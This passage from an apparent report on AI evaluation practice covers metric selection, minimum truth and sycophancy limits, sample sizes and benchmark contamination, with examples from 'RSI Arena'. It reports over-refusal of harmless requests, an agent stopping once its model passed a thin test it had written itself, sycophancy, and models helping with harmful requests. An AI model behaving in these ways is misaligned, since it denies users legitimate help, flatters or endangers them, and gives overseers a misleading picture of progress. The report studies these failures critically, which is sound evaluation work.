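Finally, AI companies use coding agents to build their next models. Huang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its models already lead about a quarter of its AI research and development, and Chen described OpenAI's research as heading towards an automated researcher. *RSI Arena* shows why coding skill would help. Its agents spent much of their time getting training to run at all, and one wrote a training program that ran about seven times faster than the standard one.

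A company has a reason to optimise for coding even if few of its users write code, because a better coding agent could speed up its work on everything else, including conversation. The company benefits first, and whether users benefit depends on what it uses the faster research to improve.

### Matching signals to uses

A sensible first step is to list what people use the product for and choose a signal for each use. Votes suit the tone of an email, tests suit a bug fix, and signals from real sessions suit a long job in which the user keeps changing the request. Rankings clearly differ between kinds of work, which supports this approach, but no study described here has compared developers who match signals to uses with developers who rely on a single score.

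The chosen tests also have to cover enough of each use. In *RSI Arena*, the agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours because its model had answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on a test the agent had written. It had used 19 of its 1,000 hours of computing time. Voters placed the model seventh of ten, and it closed only 41% of the benchmark gap. The near-perfect score was a poor guide to what remained to be done, although stopping early may not have hurt the agent's result much, since other agents used far more computing time and did worse.

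### Setting minimum levels

In a weighted average, a large enough gain in coding can make up for any loss of honesty. Minimum levels prevent this. The developer first rejects every version that makes too many false claims or agrees with too many of users' mistakes, and then picks the best of the rest by the main score:

maximise S, subject to truth ≥ t and sycophancy ≤ s.

Here S is the main score, and t and s are limits. The developer sets the limits before seeing the results so that it won't be tempted to relax one for a version that scores well.

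The case for separate limits is strong. None of the tests OpenAI required before it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update measured sycophancy. In *RSI Arena*, the instructions to the agents didn't mention safety. Voters ranked the model trained by Grok 4.7 second of ten, although by the benchmark's score it gave twice as much help with harmful requests as the base model. There is less evidence about where to set the limits, or that minimum levels work better in practice than giving truth a large weight.

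Developers also need enough test questions to tell whether a new version stays within a limit. Suppose the current model wrongly agrees with users on 10% of questions, and the developer wants to rule out a rise of 2 points or more. With about 2,800 questions per version, a new version that is no worse has an 80% chance of passing, and one that is 2 points worse has a 5% chance. Asking both versions the same questions usually reduces the number needed. With only 100 questions, a version could become noticeably more sycophantic and still pass.

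A model can satisfy a limit in an unhelpful way, so each limit needs a test for the opposite mistake. The Step-trained model in *RSI Arena* had the lowest risk on one safety benchmark, but it refused 22.8% of harmless requests, compared with 2.4% for NVIDIA's chatbot. A model can also avoid false claims by saying very little, and avoid sycophancy by contradicting users who are right. Developers should therefore check that answers contain enough useful facts and that the model agrees with users when they are right.

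### Protecting and replacing tests

Developers should keep some tests out of training and out of everyday choices between versions. The contamination of SWE-bench Verified is strong evidence for keeping answers out of training data. This takes deliberate work, because benchmark questions often turn up in public datasets. In *RSI Arena*, GPT-6 Astra found such questions in its data on each of the first two days, and both times it removed them and restarted training from the base model. MiMo-V2.6-Pro removed more than 200,000 examples in two days.

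Even a private test gradually becomes less reliable as developers use it to choose between model versions. To limit this, they can use one set of questions every day and keep another for the final few candidates. The second set should include a different kind of measure, such as experts' reviews of finished work, to reveal flaws in the first set.

Before rejecting a version for a low score, someone should read a sample of its answers. The MiniMax-trained model's answers were missing their final lines, which called for a simple format correction rather than more science training. The model was also more willing to help with harmful requests, a real problem that better formatting would not fix.

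Benchmarks stop being useful when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart, when the answers were in the models' training data, or when most of the remaining failures come from broken tasks. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench are good evidence for replacing such benchmarks, but a replacement can also be flawed. The first one OpenAI recommended had many broken tasks too.

A new version of a benchmark can change the ranking of models as well as widen the gaps between their scores. Cognition published results for eight models on both FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0. The top two stayed the same, but SWE-2 fell from third to sixth. A developer that switched benchmarks between two releases could mistake a change like this for a decline in its own model. Running both versions on the same models for a while avoids this mistake and costs much less than retraining a model unnecessarily.
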